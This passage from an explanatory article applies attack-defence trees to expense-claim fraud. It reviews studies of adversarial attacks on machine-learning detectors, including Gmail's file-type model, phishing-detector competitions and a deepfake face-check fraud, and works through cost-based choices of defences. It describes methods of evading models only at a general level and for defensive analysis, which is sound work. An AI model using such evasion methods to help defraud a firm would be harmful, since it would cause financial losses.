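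Software flaws also don't change the second step of the route. The intruder still has to alter a payment record without anyone noticing, which has a 0.5 chance of success in the firm's tree. If comparing records with an independent copy cut this chance to 0.05, the overall chance would fall to 0.01, and the intruder would lose an average of 298 euros even with the cheaper way in. Fixing every flaw would still leave other routes open, because an attacker doesn't need one to bribe an approver or deceive a clerk with a false email about new bank details.

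## Which route do real attackers choose?

Many security researchers expect most attackers to take the easiest route that works. A thief who can bribe an approver or trick a clerk into changing bank details has little reason to study the firm's model. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that criminals mostly use simple tricks because these already get past systems that use machine learning. The gradients in the title show how a model's output would respond to a small change in each part of the input, and most white-box attacks in the research literature depend on them.

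### Why a simpler attack is often better

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, point out that an attacker who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign could put a bag over the sign or knock it down instead of using specially designed stickers. These methods take no knowledge of machine learning and work in any light and from any angle.

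They make a similar argument about a guarded entrance with face recognition. Specially patterned glasses may fool the software, but an intruder would prefer a good disguise that also fools the guard. A convincing forged receipt has the same advantage over an adversarial input, because only the forgery can also fool the approver.

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product where an attacker would need an alteration that nobody could distinguish from the original, and found none. People who illegally stream boxing matches, for example, crop the picture or film a television screen, because their viewers tolerate the visible changes. A hidden alteration can still be useful, since it may go undetected for longer and is easier to deny, which helps a cheat who blames the software for misreading her receipt.

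Evtimov and colleagues came to a similar view after examining deployed systems from the inside. They consider unsophisticated attacks more probable than adversarial examples at present, and just as hard to defend against. Most of the attackers they considered couldn't make tiny changes to a model's input, and those who could had no reason to keep the changes small. Someone who controls the image file, such as a claimant whose expense app accepts existing files, can replace the whole picture. The paper gives no count of real attacks, so this view rests on the judgement of experienced people.

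Berghoff and colleagues add that ordinary attacks on the hardware, operating system or other software can change a model's inputs or outputs without touching the model itself. They also expect physical adversarial objects to take much more effort than altered files, such as those a claimant might upload, because the attacker has to allow for viewing angles, temperature and dirt on the sensor.

### Three cases from industry

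Apruzzese and colleagues, some of whom worked at Meta and other companies, support their argument with three cases. None involves payments, but each illustrates an attacker's costs.

The first is Facebook's defence against spam. The software looks for signs of automation, then checks whether the account got its access legitimately, then looks for unusual activity such as very fast posting. A model judges the content last. A spammer who sends hundreds of slightly different posts to learn from the responses is likely to fail at the automation check. He also can't tell which layer stopped him, and the same post may get a different response each time.

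Spammers earn very little per post, so they have to post in bulk, which makes them conspicuous. An expense cheat has a milder version of this problem. At 400 euros a claim, she needs many claims to earn much, and the pattern may give her away even if each claim looks ordinary. The case describes how the layers work but doesn't report how many attacks each one stops.

For the second case, a security company shared data from its detector of phishing pages, which are fake websites that steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector gave uncertain results for 9,174 pages imitating the 40 most targeted websites. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of these to find 100 that might be adversarial examples. The others were unlike the training data, for instance because a brand had a new logo.

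The 100 phishing pages used simple tricks, and some used several. The company's name appeared in a different style on 25 pages, the logo was blurry on 23, and 20 used cropping. Phishers have used such tricks against text recognition for decades. The researchers saw no sign that anyone had calculated a gradient.

This is good evidence that simple tricks are common, but weaker evidence that sophisticated ones are rare, because the sample contained only pages that the detector had classified with low confidence. The detector would have classified a well-made adversarial page as harmless with high confidence, so nobody would have reviewed it. Apruzzese and colleagues also acknowledge that a picture alone can't prove how the attacker made it.

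The tricks may not help an expense cheat much either. A phisher only needs the detector to miss the company's name, whereas a cheat needs the model to read a particular kind of wrong amount. If she blurs the total, the model will probably output a low confidence score and the claim will go to a person.

The third case is a competition from 2021. Contestants had 42 days to alter ten phishing pages so that they looked the same but passed seven detectors. The detectors returned a probability for each page, and contestants could submit as often as they liked. Four teams got all ten pages past all seven detectors, and the organisers ranked them by the number of queries:

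| Place | Queries | Day of last submission |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 320 | 42 |
| 2 | 343 | 41 |
| 3 | 608 | 12 |
| 4 | 9,982 | 42 |

The winning team of two people used the fewest queries but finished on the last day. A single person took third place and finished in 12 days. The fourth team probably automated most of its work. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that the number of queries is a poor measure of an attacker's effort, because it doesn't account for time and expertise.

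How poor a measure it is depends on the price of a query. Suppose a day's work costs 200 euros and the winners worked on all 42 days, which is an upper limit. If queries were free, first place would have cost 16,800 euros and third place 2,400. If each query were a failed claim costing 200 euros at the example firm, first place would have cost 80,800 euros and third place 124,000. The winners' careful method would then have been cheaper, but still far too expensive for someone who wants 400 euros a claim.

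A simple method also won a 2020 malware competition, which the paper covers in an appendix. Contestants had to get 50 malicious programs past several detectors. The winners hid each program inside another one and got all 50 past every detector, including the winner of the defenders' half of the contest, which stopped 77% of the submitted malware.

Research papers rarely give the cost figures needed to compare these routes. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave a cost in money, and none counted people's working time. A firm therefore has to estimate most of the cost of a step such as "make an image that the model misreads".

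### Could attackers be using gradients unnoticed?

In August 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues searched a public database of more than 1,600 AI failures and found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". But a successful attack may never reach such a database. A company that pays 384 euros for an 84-euro dinner may not notice, or may record the overpayment as a reading error. Apruzzese and colleagues concede on a conference poster that real attackers may compute gradients, but say that nobody can prove it yet.

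Some later papers repeat the claim without adding evidence. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on network intrusion detection, cites Apruzzese and colleagues as saying that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade such a detector. It adds that outsiders can't see a deployed model's gradients and that operators don't design these systems for outsiders to query. These obstacles make the claim more plausible, but they aren't evidence from a new search for attacks.

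### Did the attacker have an easier alternative?

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) give a medical example in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*. An attacker could alter a scan so that a model changes a diagnosis from benign to cancer. To do this unnoticed, the attacker would need access to the hospital's data, and anyone with that access could more easily change the patient's record.

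The example works for an intruder, but the person who wants the money may be the one who supplies the scan. Finlayson and colleagues, who described the attack on scans, saw medical billing as a motive for it. If an insurer runs its own model on the image before paying, a clinic gains nothing by editing only its own records. The clinic could alter the image, but it could also send a genuine scan of a different patient who has cancer. That would be a visible forgery and would need no machine learning, so even here the clinic has a simpler option than attacking the model.

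Raff and colleagues also reviewed eight reported "real-world" attacks, taken mainly from MITRE's ATLAS catalogue, and noted what limited the risk in each.

| Reported attack | What limited the risk, according to Raff and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Harmless text added to malware to fool an antivirus product | Third party disclosed it to the maker |
| Translation model copied through queries | Academic test; copying a full product would take too much effort |
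| Face-recognition company's data and code left open to anyone | Third party disclosed it to the company |
| Printed patch on a hat to avoid face recognition | Academic test; draws attention to the wearer; easier alternatives |
| Spam filter evaded with a copy of its model | Disclosed to the maker; other parts of the filter still worked |
| Face check passed to issue false tax invoices | Ordinary security could largely have prevented it |
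| Google's search results copied | Nothing listed, but nobody needed machine learning |
| Sound that fools speaker recognition | Academic test; needs special conditions; ordinary security would help |

Only the hat drew the objection that an easier alternative existed. The objection to four of the eight attacks was that they wouldn't achieve what a real attacker wants. The review therefore supports the view that attackers take the easiest route less directly than the medical example does. It also can't show how common attacks on models are compared with simpler ones, because Raff and colleagues left out cases carried out without machine learning.

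### The Chinese tax-invoice fraud

The false tax invoice case is the only one of the eight in which criminals used the attack to commit a large fraud. A still photograph wouldn't pass a face check that requires a living person, so the group used deepfake software to animate the photographs it had bought. The table lists the steps in order.

| Step | Did it attack a model? |
|---|---|
| Buy personal data and photographs | No |
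| Animate the photographs | No, but it used AI as a tool |
| Replace the camera picture with the video | No, it attacked the software around the model |
| Pass the face check | Yes |
| Issue false invoices | No |

Only one of the five steps deceived a model, and that step did not require computing a gradient. The video was closer to a visible forgery than to a typical adversarial input, because a person watching it would probably have seen the right face moving naturally. Training the model to resist adversarial inputs might not have helped, because the model correctly recognised the face in the video.

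Raff and colleagues think the government made the system needlessly vulnerable by relying on faces. They suggest registering people in person and giving each a cryptographic key for signing invoices. The stolen photographs would then have been useless without the keys.

The size of the fraud is uncertain. Raff and colleagues write that the group fraudulently obtained $77 million, whereas the South China Morning Post gave $76.2 million as the total of the false invoices. An invoice's face value can be much larger than the profit from issuing it, so an attack tree shouldn't use the $77 million as the attacker's gain. The case still shows that deceiving a model can make a large fraud possible.

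### When the model is the easier target

Gmail is the best-documented exception to the view that attackers have easier options than attacking the model. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) examines how Gmail scans attachments. Running every specialised scanner on every file would be too slow, so a model called Magika identifies each file's type, which helps determine which scanner examines it. If Magika misidentifies a PDF as another file type, the PDF scanner may never examine it.

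Hiding malware from the specialised scanner is normally laborious. Fooling Magika was much easier because Google had published the same model that it used in Gmail, so the researchers could calculate gradients on their own computers. They tested seven common file types and changed only parts of each file that don't affect how it works, such as comments. Changing 13 bytes was enough to fool Magika in 90% of cases.

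With Google's permission, the researchers then sent a malicious PDF through Gmail to their own account, and Gmail delivered it. They had chosen a file that popular antivirus programs didn't detect, removed its ".pdf" ending and altered it to get past older file-type checks as well. Without the ending, some victims' computers might fail to open the file. The full attack therefore took several steps, and the paper demonstrates it for one file. It doesn't compare the hours spent on the attack with the hours needed to disguise the malware in the usual way.

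The attack was harder without access to the exact model. When the target was a retrained version of the same model, files altered by ten bytes using a single substitute model fooled it only 35% of the time. Using many substitutes at once raised the success rate again. Google has since deployed a defence that processes files with a secret key. Against this defence, an attacker with 512 substitutes had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time.

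The example firm would have a similar weakness if it sorted its documents with a published model it hadn't modified and ran fewer checks on some types. Getting a receipt into the wrong category is easier than making a model read a particular amount.

Attackers can also exploit antivirus programs, because anyone can buy a copy and study it. In the first case in the table by Raff and colleagues, outsiders studied the product to find text that made it treat a file as harmless, then added that text to malware. The example firm doesn't give claimants its fraud model, so they can't study it in this way.

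Raff and colleagues also accept that the easiest route can change. If a company improves only its ordinary security and its models' accuracy, they expect that attacking the models will eventually take the least effort. They name banks among the organisations at special risk, because the rewards are high and the attacks never stop.

### Five routes at the example firm

The example firm's tree has five branches, and we have yet to calculate the expected profit for two of them. As before, a successful claim brings 400 euros, a failed one costs 200, and all the other figures are invented.

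Suppose the cheat spends 25 euros altering an old receipt in a way that a person could also notice, and this altered duplicate has a 0.6 chance of being paid. Her expected profit is 0.6 × 400 − 25 − 0.4 × 200 = 135 euros per claim.

For a machine-only alteration, suppose she spends 700 euros developing a method on a substitute model. There is a 0.3 chance that the method works on the firm's model, and she can find out before she submits anything. If it doesn't work, she gives up. If it does, each claim has a 0.8 chance of passing the remaining checks, which gives 0.8 × 400 − 0.2 × 200 = 280 euros per claim. Her expected profit over *N* claims is

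0.3 × 280*N* − 700 = 84*N* − 700

This is negative for eight claims and positive from the ninth. The table compares all five routes.

| Route | 1 claim | 10 claims | 50 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered duplicate | 135 | 1,350 | 6,750 |
| Forged receipt | 90 | 900 | 4,500 |
| Machine-only alteration | −616 | 140 | 3,500 |
| System access, used once | 820 | 820 | 820 |
| Unaltered duplicate | −25 | −250 | −1,250 |

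System access is still the most profitable route for a single fraud, but altered duplicates become more profitable at the seventh claim. At one claim a week, 50 claims would take about a year. This is plausible because the expense frauds in ACFE's figures ran for a median of 18 months.

Whether an adversarial input is profitable depends on how often the cheat can reuse the method. Spending 700 euros to gain 400 once loses money, but it may be worthwhile for someone who can spread the cost over many claims, or for a group that sells altered receipts to employees at many firms with the same software.

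Reuse only helps if success on one receipt carries over to the next. Suppose instead that the method works on 30% of receipts, independently, and the cheat can't tell in advance which ones. Each claim then has a 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 chance of success and loses her 56 euros on average, so each further claim increases her expected loss. Song and Shmatikov's attack on text recognition would be closer to this case, since an altered word stopped working when they moved it to another document.

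The figures in the table also depend on her being able to carry on after each failed claim by paying 200 euros. If the first failure ended the scheme, on average she would submit 2.5 altered duplicates and make about 338 euros, or submit two forged receipts and make 180 euros. A working machine-only method would last for five claims on average and bring in 1,400 euros. But she has only a 0.3 chance of having one, so her average income would be 420 euros, less than the 700 euros she spent. System access would then be the best route again.

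### Switching between routes

A cheat who tries the machine-only route and fails could still submit altered duplicates, an option the table also leaves out. If she expects to make 50 claims, she has a 0.3 chance of earning 280 euros a claim and a 0.7 chance of earning 135. This averages 178.50 euros a claim, or 8,225 euros in total after the 700 euros for development. That is more than the 6,750 euros from altered duplicates alone, although the machine-only route looked much worse by itself. Trying it first pays for anyone who expects to make at least 17 claims.

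The cheapest-route argument is weaker for patient attackers, because an experiment with the model costs them a fixed amount and they can return to the simpler route if it fails. But they need to test the method privately, and few claimants can.

The ranking also changes when the firm blocks the simpler routes, as Raff and colleagues expect. In earlier calculations, the attacker lost an average of 158 euros on an altered duplicate when the firm matched receipts on their content, and 88 on a forged receipt when it used a forgery detector. If neither check affected machine-only alterations, they would become the most profitable route over 50 claims, at 3,500 euros, without any attacker becoming more skilled. But the content check works on the fields that the model reads, so it might also stop some machine-only alterations.

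### Have AI coding agents made attacks on models cheaper?

The competitions and industry cases date from 2020 to 2022, before AI agents could write and test large amounts of software. At that time, Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, explained why his team gave adversarial examples low priority. Apruzzese and colleagues quote him as saying that the expensive part is building a tool that produces many different attacks without leaving a recognisable trace, not calculating the altered input. He expected Sophos to block most published attacks within hours if someone used them on a large scale.

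Writing such a tool is the kind of work coding agents do, so his argument has probably become weaker since 2022. No published study appears to measure how much an agent lowers the cost of attacking a document model. The available evidence is indirect. The surge in reported software flaws suggests AI is good at finding weaknesses in ordinary code, but making a model misread a receipt is a different task.

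Berlin's point about scale also applies more to some attackers than to others. Battista Biggio, a researcher in the same discussion, was thinking of subtler attacks, and Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that the two sides had different attackers in mind. An employee who submits one altered receipt a week leaves a defender few traces to compare, while a service that sold thousands of them would leave many more.

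At the example firm, cheaper development would make the machine-only route profitable sooner, but over 50 claims it would still make less than forged receipts. If an agent cut the development cost from 700 to 100 euros, the route would become profitable at the second claim instead of the ninth, and would make 4,100 euros over 50 claims. If development were free, it would make 4,200 euros.

A higher chance of success would change more. If an agent doubled the method's chance of working from 0.3 to 0.6 and the cost stayed at 700 euros, the route would make 7,700 euros, more than altered duplicates. An agent can write the code and try many substitutes, which helped against Magika, but it can't supply the firm's own model or its confidence scores.

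A lower development cost matters most to a cheat who is willing to switch methods. If development cost 100 euros, trying the machine-only method before falling back on altered duplicates would pay off from the third claim instead of the seventeenth. More people might then experiment with the model, even if most ended up submitting altered duplicates.

AI has made the rival routes cheaper too, as the one-cent edits by Wu and colleagues showed.

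## How does the tree show where to spend on defence?

To spend well on defence, a firm has to work out which route would become the cheat's most profitable after each purchase. At the example firm, altered duplicates bring her the most, 6,750 euros over 50 claims. Even if the firm bought a better duplicate check that stopped all of them, she could switch to forged receipts and make 4,500 euros, so her profit would fall by only a third.

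### Adding defences to the tree

An attack-defence tree contains the defender's steps as well as the attacker's. *Attack–defense trees* (Kordy, Mauw and colleagues, 2014) allows any step to have a countermeasure, which the other side can counter in turn. An attacker's step that has a countermeasure succeeds if she completes it and the countermeasure fails. The older "defence trees", described in the survey *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013), had countermeasures only at the leaves.

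Kordy and colleagues give the example of a data centre that requires strong passwords, because attackers can guess ordinary words. Employees then write the passwords on sticky notes or reuse them elsewhere, which gives attackers another way in. Part of the forgery branch at the example firm could look like this:

- Attack: produce a receipt with a false amount
  - Defence: ask the restaurant to confirm the amount
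    - Attack: put a false telephone number on the receipt
      - Defence: look up the restaurant's number independently

The confirmation is worth little without the independent look-up, so the firm should budget for the two together.

### Choosing defences on a budget

A defence can cost more than the risk it removes, especially when the risk is low, as *Fast and Optimal Countermeasure Selection for Attack Defence Trees* points out. The simplest way to find the best set is to try every combination, but 20 possible defences already allow more than a million. Kordy and Wideł (2017), in *How well can I secure my system?*, use integer programming instead, a standard method for optimising yes-or-no choices. They first list each attack with the smallest sets of defences that would stop it, and then

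minimise *z*₁ + … + *z*ₙ, subject to *c*₁*x*₁ + … + *c*ₘ*x*ₘ ≤ *B*

Here *x* is 1 for each defence the defender buys and 0 for the others, *c* is the cost of each defence and *B* is the budget. Each *z* is 1 if its attack still works, and further inequalities keep it at 1 unless the defender has bought every defence in at least one of the sets that stop that attack. With small changes, the same program can minimise the damage of the worst remaining attack or maximise the cost of the cheapest remaining attack.

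In the paper's example, Eve wants Bob's Windows password, and Bob has 50 minutes to learn how to protect it. He can learn to encrypt his disk with a password in 20 minutes, or with a key file on a separate disk in 30 minutes. It would take him 25 minutes to learn not to type passwords while someone is watching. Learning to choose a password that resists cracking software would take 60 minutes, which is more time than he has.

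Bob's best choice is password encryption and the training, which together stop all four attacks in the calculation. If the training took 45 minutes, he should instead learn both kinds of encryption, which stop three of the four. Eve could still succeed by both watching him type and stealing the key disk.

Bob is less safe than this result suggests, because Eve can also try to guess the password. The program counts only attacks that a defence in the tree can stop, and the tree contains no defence against guessing, so the result leaves that attack out. An analyst should therefore compare the result with the full list of attacks.

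A tree's size is a poor guide to computing time. In tests on random trees, Kordy and Wideł needed about 19 minutes to solve the optimisation problem for a tree with 28 nodes and a hundredth of a second for one with 500. They assume that every action succeeds, so a defence either stops an attack or does nothing. Most defences at the example firm only lower an attack's chance of success, but the firm has few enough options to compare them by hand.

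### A student and his electricity meter

Fila and Wideł, in *Attack–defense trees for abusing optical power meters*, applied integer programming to a student who wants his meter to record less electricity than he uses. He can reprogram it himself, get a technician to do it by bribery or threats, or take a job as a technician. The tree has 68 nodes and 33 possible attacks. They calculated the electricity company's best choice for three budgets and two goals:

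| Budget in euros | Goal | Best defences | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | Stop the most attacks | Authentication for changes to the meter; background checks on new staff | 29 of 33 stopped |
| 20,000 | Make the cheapest attack dearer | Less information about staff online and in the rubbish; background checks | Cheapest attack costs 14 euros |
| 30,000 | Stop the most attacks | Authentication; background checks; less information online | 31 of 33 stopped |
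| 30,000 | Make the cheapest attack dearer | Less information online and in the rubbish; background checks; staff warnings about tricks | Cheapest attack costs 14 euros |
| 40,000 | Either | Authentication; less information online and in the rubbish; background checks | All 33 stopped |

The cheaper sets of defences shifted attackers to other methods. Requiring authentication left only attacks through a technician. Protecting information about the staff left only attacks in which the student reprograms the meter himself.

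The best choice of defences also depends on whether the company wants to make attacks more expensive or less likely to succeed. For 19,520 euros, it could raise the cost of the cheapest attack from nothing to 14 euros, the price of parts for a home-made optical probe, which connects to the meter. But the student could buy a probe for 71.20 euros, and by the study's estimates his chance of success would then be 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.75 = 0.64. Authentication and background checks would together cost less, at 13,920 euros, and the best remaining attack against them would have a 0.41 chance of success.

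Spending another 1,500 euros on staff warnings left the cost of the cheapest attack at 14 euros. Stopping every attack costs 33,120 euros, so a company with 30,000 euros might do better to wait until it can afford all the defences.

### Following the cheat from route to route

The example firm can do a similar calculation with four measures. Suppose each one affects only the route it targets, except for a cap on claims, which limits every route that uses claims. The firm gives company cards to employees who need more than eight claims a year, so the cap doesn't stop honest work. The chances of success with the measures in place are invented, like the earlier ones.

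| Measure added | Effect on the route it targets | Best route afterwards | Profit over 50 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | Altered duplicate | 6,750 |
| Matching receipts on content | Chance falls from 0.6 to 0.3 | Forged receipt | 4,500 |
| Confirmation by the issuer | Chance falls from 0.5 to 0.3 | Machine-only alteration | 3,500 |
| Cap of eight claims per account | Profit falls from 3,500 to −28 | System access | 820 |
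| Second approver | Chance falls from 0.1 to 0.02 | None | – |

With content matching, each altered duplicate has an expected profit of 0.3 × 400 − 25 − 0.7 × 200 = −45 euros. The check catches seven copies in ten here, compared with nine in ten in the earlier calculation, because this cheat also changes a detail that the check compares. Confirmation by the issuer reduces the expected profit from a forged receipt to 0.3 × 400 − 10 − 0.7 × 200 = −30 euros.

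The cap works differently because it does not change the chance of success. Developing a machine-only method costs 700 euros and each claim brings in 84 euros on average, so a cheat who makes eight claims loses 28 euros. With a second approver, the expected return from system access is 0.02 × 20,000 − 1,000 − 0.98 × 200 = −796 euros. The 0.02 chance of success means that a cheat who has got past everything else has only a one in five chance of getting past the second approver.

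All the routes now lose money for the attacker, and the firm has not changed its model. Even when the machine-only alteration was the attacker's best remaining route, the firm didn't need a robust model, which is one that keeps its accuracy on adversarial inputs.

### The order of purchases

The firm should buy the cap first, even though it comes third in this sequence. By itself, the cap cuts the profit from altered duplicates from 6,750 to 1,080 euros and the profit from forged receipts from 4,500 to 720. Suppose the cap costs 500 euros a year to run, content matching 2,000, the second approver 3,000 and confirmation by issuers 6,000. For each budget, the table shows the set of defences that leaves the cheat with the lowest profit.

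| Budget | Measures | Cheat's best route | Her profit | Firm's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Altered duplicate | 6,750 | 12,000 |
| 500 | Cap | Altered duplicate | 1,080 | 1,920 |
| 2,500 | Cap, content matching | System access | 820 | 2,000 |
| 5,500 | Cap, content matching, second approver | Forged receipt | 720 | 1,600 |
| 11,500 | All four | None | 0 | 0 |

Content matching lowers the cheat's profit but slightly raises the firm's expected loss, because she switches from small claims to system access, which seldom works but costs the firm 20,000 euros when it does. But few employees could attempt that. Someone who can only submit receipts would turn to forgery, and the firm's expected loss would fall to 1,600 euros. The right purchase therefore depends on whether more of the firm's cheats can attempt system access or can only submit receipts.

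A defence budget between 5,500 and 11,500 euros reduces the cheat's profit no more than a budget of 5,500 euros does. The last 6,000 euros pay for confirmation by issuers, which prevents an expected loss of 1,600 euros per cheat, so this spending is worthwhile only if the firm expects at least four such cheats a year.

A defence can also be worth less when another is already in place. In Yamaguchi and Aoki's tests on a clothing classifier, making query access harder halved the chance of a successful attack when they used it alone. Once they had limited the number of queries, the same measure lowered the chance only from 0.0000279 to 0.0000277. A firm that adds up the separate benefits of its defences would count much of the same protection twice.

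Fraud can still be profitable under the cap. Two colleagues who share a machine-only method can submit 16 claims between them and make 644 euros. If AI coding agents cut the development cost to 100 euros, even one person would make 572 euros from eight claims. The firm could send the ninth claim to a reviewer instead of refusing it, which would be easier on honest employees. A reviewer would probably catch a machine-only alteration but might well approve a good forgery.

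### When does a robust model pay?

Robust models are usually less accurate on ordinary inputs and cost more to train. Raff and colleagues estimate the extra computing at 100 to over 1,000 times that of a normal model. Based on a comparison of expected costs, they advise most companies against the expense.

Let *A* be the normal model's accuracy, *p* the share of documents that are attacks, *n* the cost of an ordinary error and *a* the cost of a successful attack. The robust model's accuracy is lower by *z*. Raff and colleagues assume that every attack on the normal model succeeds, and that the robust model misreads attacked documents only as often as ordinary ones. The expected costs per document are

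normal model: *n*(1 − *p*)(1 − *A*) + *pa*

robust model: *n*(1 − *p*)(1 − *A* + *z*) + *pa*(1 − *A* + *z*)

Setting these equal gives the largest loss of accuracy that the firm should accept:

*z* = *paA* / (*n*(1 − *p*) + *pa*)

The equations in the published paper differ slightly from this. One lacks a *z*, and another has a minus sign where the assumptions require a plus. These look like misprints, because the paper's conclusions for equal costs match the corrected equations.

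In the paper's example, the normal model is 95% accurate, 1% of documents are attacks, and an attack costs the same as an ordinary error. The robust model may then be at most 0.95 percentage points less accurate. This limit changes greatly if attacks cost more, and it also changes if fewer of them succeed. Raff and colleagues cite research in which attackers with partial knowledge of the model succeeded at most 33% of the time. If attacks on the normal model succeed at rate *s*, *s* − (1 − *A*) replaces *A* in the numerator.

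| Cost of a successful attack | Acceptable loss if every attack succeeds | Acceptable loss if 33% succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Same as an ordinary error | 0.95 points | 0.28 points |
| 10 times as much | 8.7 points | 2.6 points |
| 100 times as much | 48 points | 14 points |

At a loss of 48 points, which sounds absurd, attacks would cost as much as misreading every ordinary document. The general advice against robust models therefore depends on the two kinds of error costing nearly the same. Raff and colleagues accept that the costs may differ by orders of magnitude, for instance when a fraudster moves a loan abroad. They also make exceptions for banks, governments and companies whose models many customers use.

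At the example firm, the small number of attacks matters more than how much each one costs relative to an ordinary misreading. Suppose the firm handles 100,000 receipts a year, of which ten are adversarial inputs. An ordinary misreading costs 10 euros to correct, and a successful attack costs 300, the difference between 84 and 384 euros. If the current model is 95% accurate and attacks always succeed, an equally accurate robust model would prevent about 2,850 euros in false payments. If the robust model were two points less accurate, the additional misreadings would cost about 20,000 euros. It would save the firm money only if it lowered accuracy by no more than about 0.28 points, before counting any extra training cost.

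In the Crédit Agricole tests, adversarial training lowered accuracy on clean pages by less than two points, so the loss may be smaller than this example assumes. But those models sorted pages by type and didn't read amounts.

Training costs make a robust model harder to justify for a small firm. The other costs in the formula are per document, so the firm has to spread the extra training cost over all the documents the model will read. A software supplier that reads receipts for thousands of companies can spread it over far more documents than the example firm can.

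The formula also counts every attack the robust model stops as money saved, but the firm still loses money if the cheat switches to forged receipts. At the example firm, buying a robust model first would not affect the cheat's best route, the altered duplicate. The model would be more useful after content matching and confirmation by issuers, as a substitute for the cap. To remove the cheat's profit over 50 claims, it would have to cut the machine-only method's chance of working from 0.3 to 0.05.

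### Lockouts after repeated failures

Evtimov and colleagues recommend that systems stop processing someone's inputs after several wrong ones, because attackers in their tests seldom succeeded at the first try. Suppose the example firm blocks an account after three rejected claims instead of using the cap. The cheat could submit 7.5 altered duplicates on average and make about 1,010 euros, close to the 1,080 she would make under the cap. With a working machine-only method, which fails less often, she could submit 15 claims on average and make 560 euros, whereas under the cap she would make a small loss.

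Lockouts can also block honest people. If the firm wrongly rejects 2% of genuine claims, an employee who submits 50 a year has about an 8% chance of at least three rejections. If the limit is two rejections, her chance of reaching it rises to 26%. The firm could send a blocked employee's later claims to a reviewer so she still gets her money. Evtimov and colleagues don't report how many honest users a lockout would affect.

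### Hidden scores and retraining

An attacker who sees the model's confidence score can tell whether each small change to an image helped. Raff and colleagues therefore suggest that a face-recognition service return only "match" or "no match". The attacks on cheque software needed thousands of scores, so hiding the scores should make similar attacks much harder. It wouldn't stop an attacker who prepares images on a substitute model.

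Withholding feedback also affects honest claimants. An employee who is told that the total is unreadable can take a better photograph, but a cheat learns from the same message that her alteration had an effect. The firm can give simple reasons like this without showing numerical scores.

Retraining the model can stop an attack from working. Raff and colleagues suggest retraining quarterly, though they don't measure the effect. If each new version forced the cheat to spend another 700 euros on development, her profit from machine-only alterations over 50 claims would fall from 3,500 to 1,400 euros. With monthly retraining, she would lose money on them.

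Those figures probably overstate the benefit. Files altered to fool one version of Google's file-type model sometimes also fooled a retrained version. Each new version can also introduce its own errors, so the firm has to test it before use.

### Random audits

A firm that audits a random 2% of paid claims has a 64% chance of picking at least one of 50 false ones, but only a 15% chance of picking one of eight. The cap therefore makes audits less effective against each cheat. To get back to 64%, the firm would have to audit about 12% of claims.

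An audit can still deter a cheat who has a lot to lose. Eight forged receipts under the cap bring her 720 euros. On average the firm pays four of them, and the chance that an audit picks at least one paid forgery is about 7.7%. If being caught cost her 10,000 euros, perhaps because she lost her job, that risk would reduce her expected profit by about 770 euros and make the scheme unprofitable. The auditor would have to recognise the forgery, for example by contacting the restaurant. Confirming 2% of receipts this way would be much cheaper than confirming all of them.

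Another reason Raff and colleagues recommend audits is that they put an upper limit on *p*, the share of documents that are attacks. If auditors examine 2,000 random documents and find no attacks, the firm can be 95% confident that *p* is less than about 0.15%. This limit covers only attacks that the auditors can recognise. Audits place little burden on honest employees, who mainly have to keep their receipts and sometimes answer questions.

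### How wrong can the numbers be?

The firm doesn't need an exact chance of success for each route. It mainly needs to know whether the chance is above the break-even point, which for a single attempt is

*p* = (*c* + *F*) / (*G* + *F*)

where *p* now stands for the chance of success, *c* for the cost of the attempt, *F* for the loss on failure and *G* for the gain. A forged receipt breaks even at (10 + 200) / (400 + 200) = 0.35.

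| Route | Chance with the measure in place | Chance needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Altered duplicate | 0.30 | 0.375 |
| Forged receipt | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Machine-only alteration, eight claims | 0.30 | 0.3125 |
| System access | 0.02 | 0.059 |

For the machine-only alteration, the chance is the attacker's chance of developing a method that works. The second approver leaves the widest margin, since the firm could underestimate the chance by a factor of nearly three and system access would still lose the attacker money. It would become profitable again only if an attacker who got past the first approver also got past the second about 60% of the time, which could happen if one deceptive email fooled both.

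The other margins are small. If confirmation by issuers lowered a forgery's chance of success only to 0.4, the cheat would make 30 euros per claim on average. The firm would need to send more than 300 test forgeries through its process to tell a chance of 0.30 from one of 0.35 with reasonable confidence.

The cheat's loss when a claim is rejected matters at least as much as her chance of success. If a rejected claim cost her only 50 euros, she would make an average of 75 euros per forged receipt even with a 0.3 chance of success. If it cost her 400 euros, she would lose money on average at the original chance of 0.5, even if issuers confirmed no receipts. Following up rejected claims may therefore protect the firm as much as a better forgery check would, and it doesn't burden people whose claims are accepted.

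Estimates from people are less reliable than such tests. For the electricity meter, seven participants with backgrounds like the student's estimated the attacker's costs and probabilities of success, each taking about an hour. Fila and Wideł advise against averaging such estimates, because some people may have misunderstood the question, but they did average the probabilities. They also multiplied the probabilities of steps as if the steps were independent, which they rarely are in practice. They conclude that trees are "not the silver bullet" and recommend combining them with other methods, such as penetration testing, in which experts try to break into the system.

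### Missing routes and attackers who adapt

A missing branch can do more harm than a wrong number. The example firm's tree still doesn't cover an employee who claims a private dinner as a business one. If the claim had a 0.7 chance of success, a 400-euro dinner would be worth 0.7 × 400 − 0.3 × 200 = 220 euros to her on average. Eight dinners would bring her an average of 1,760 euros, even with all four measures in place and every route in the tree unprofitable for the attacker.

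Attackers also change their methods after a defence appears. Evtimov and colleagues note that attackers who knew how a defence worked have repeatedly defeated models that scored well on fixed tests. Ordinary checks can fail in the same way. A cheat who learns that the firm compares the date and the amount will change both, and the 0.3 chance for altered duplicates may no longer hold. The firm can add the cheat's response to an attack-defence tree only after someone has thought of it, so it should repeat its tests with people who know about the new check.

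### Do trees lead to better decisions?

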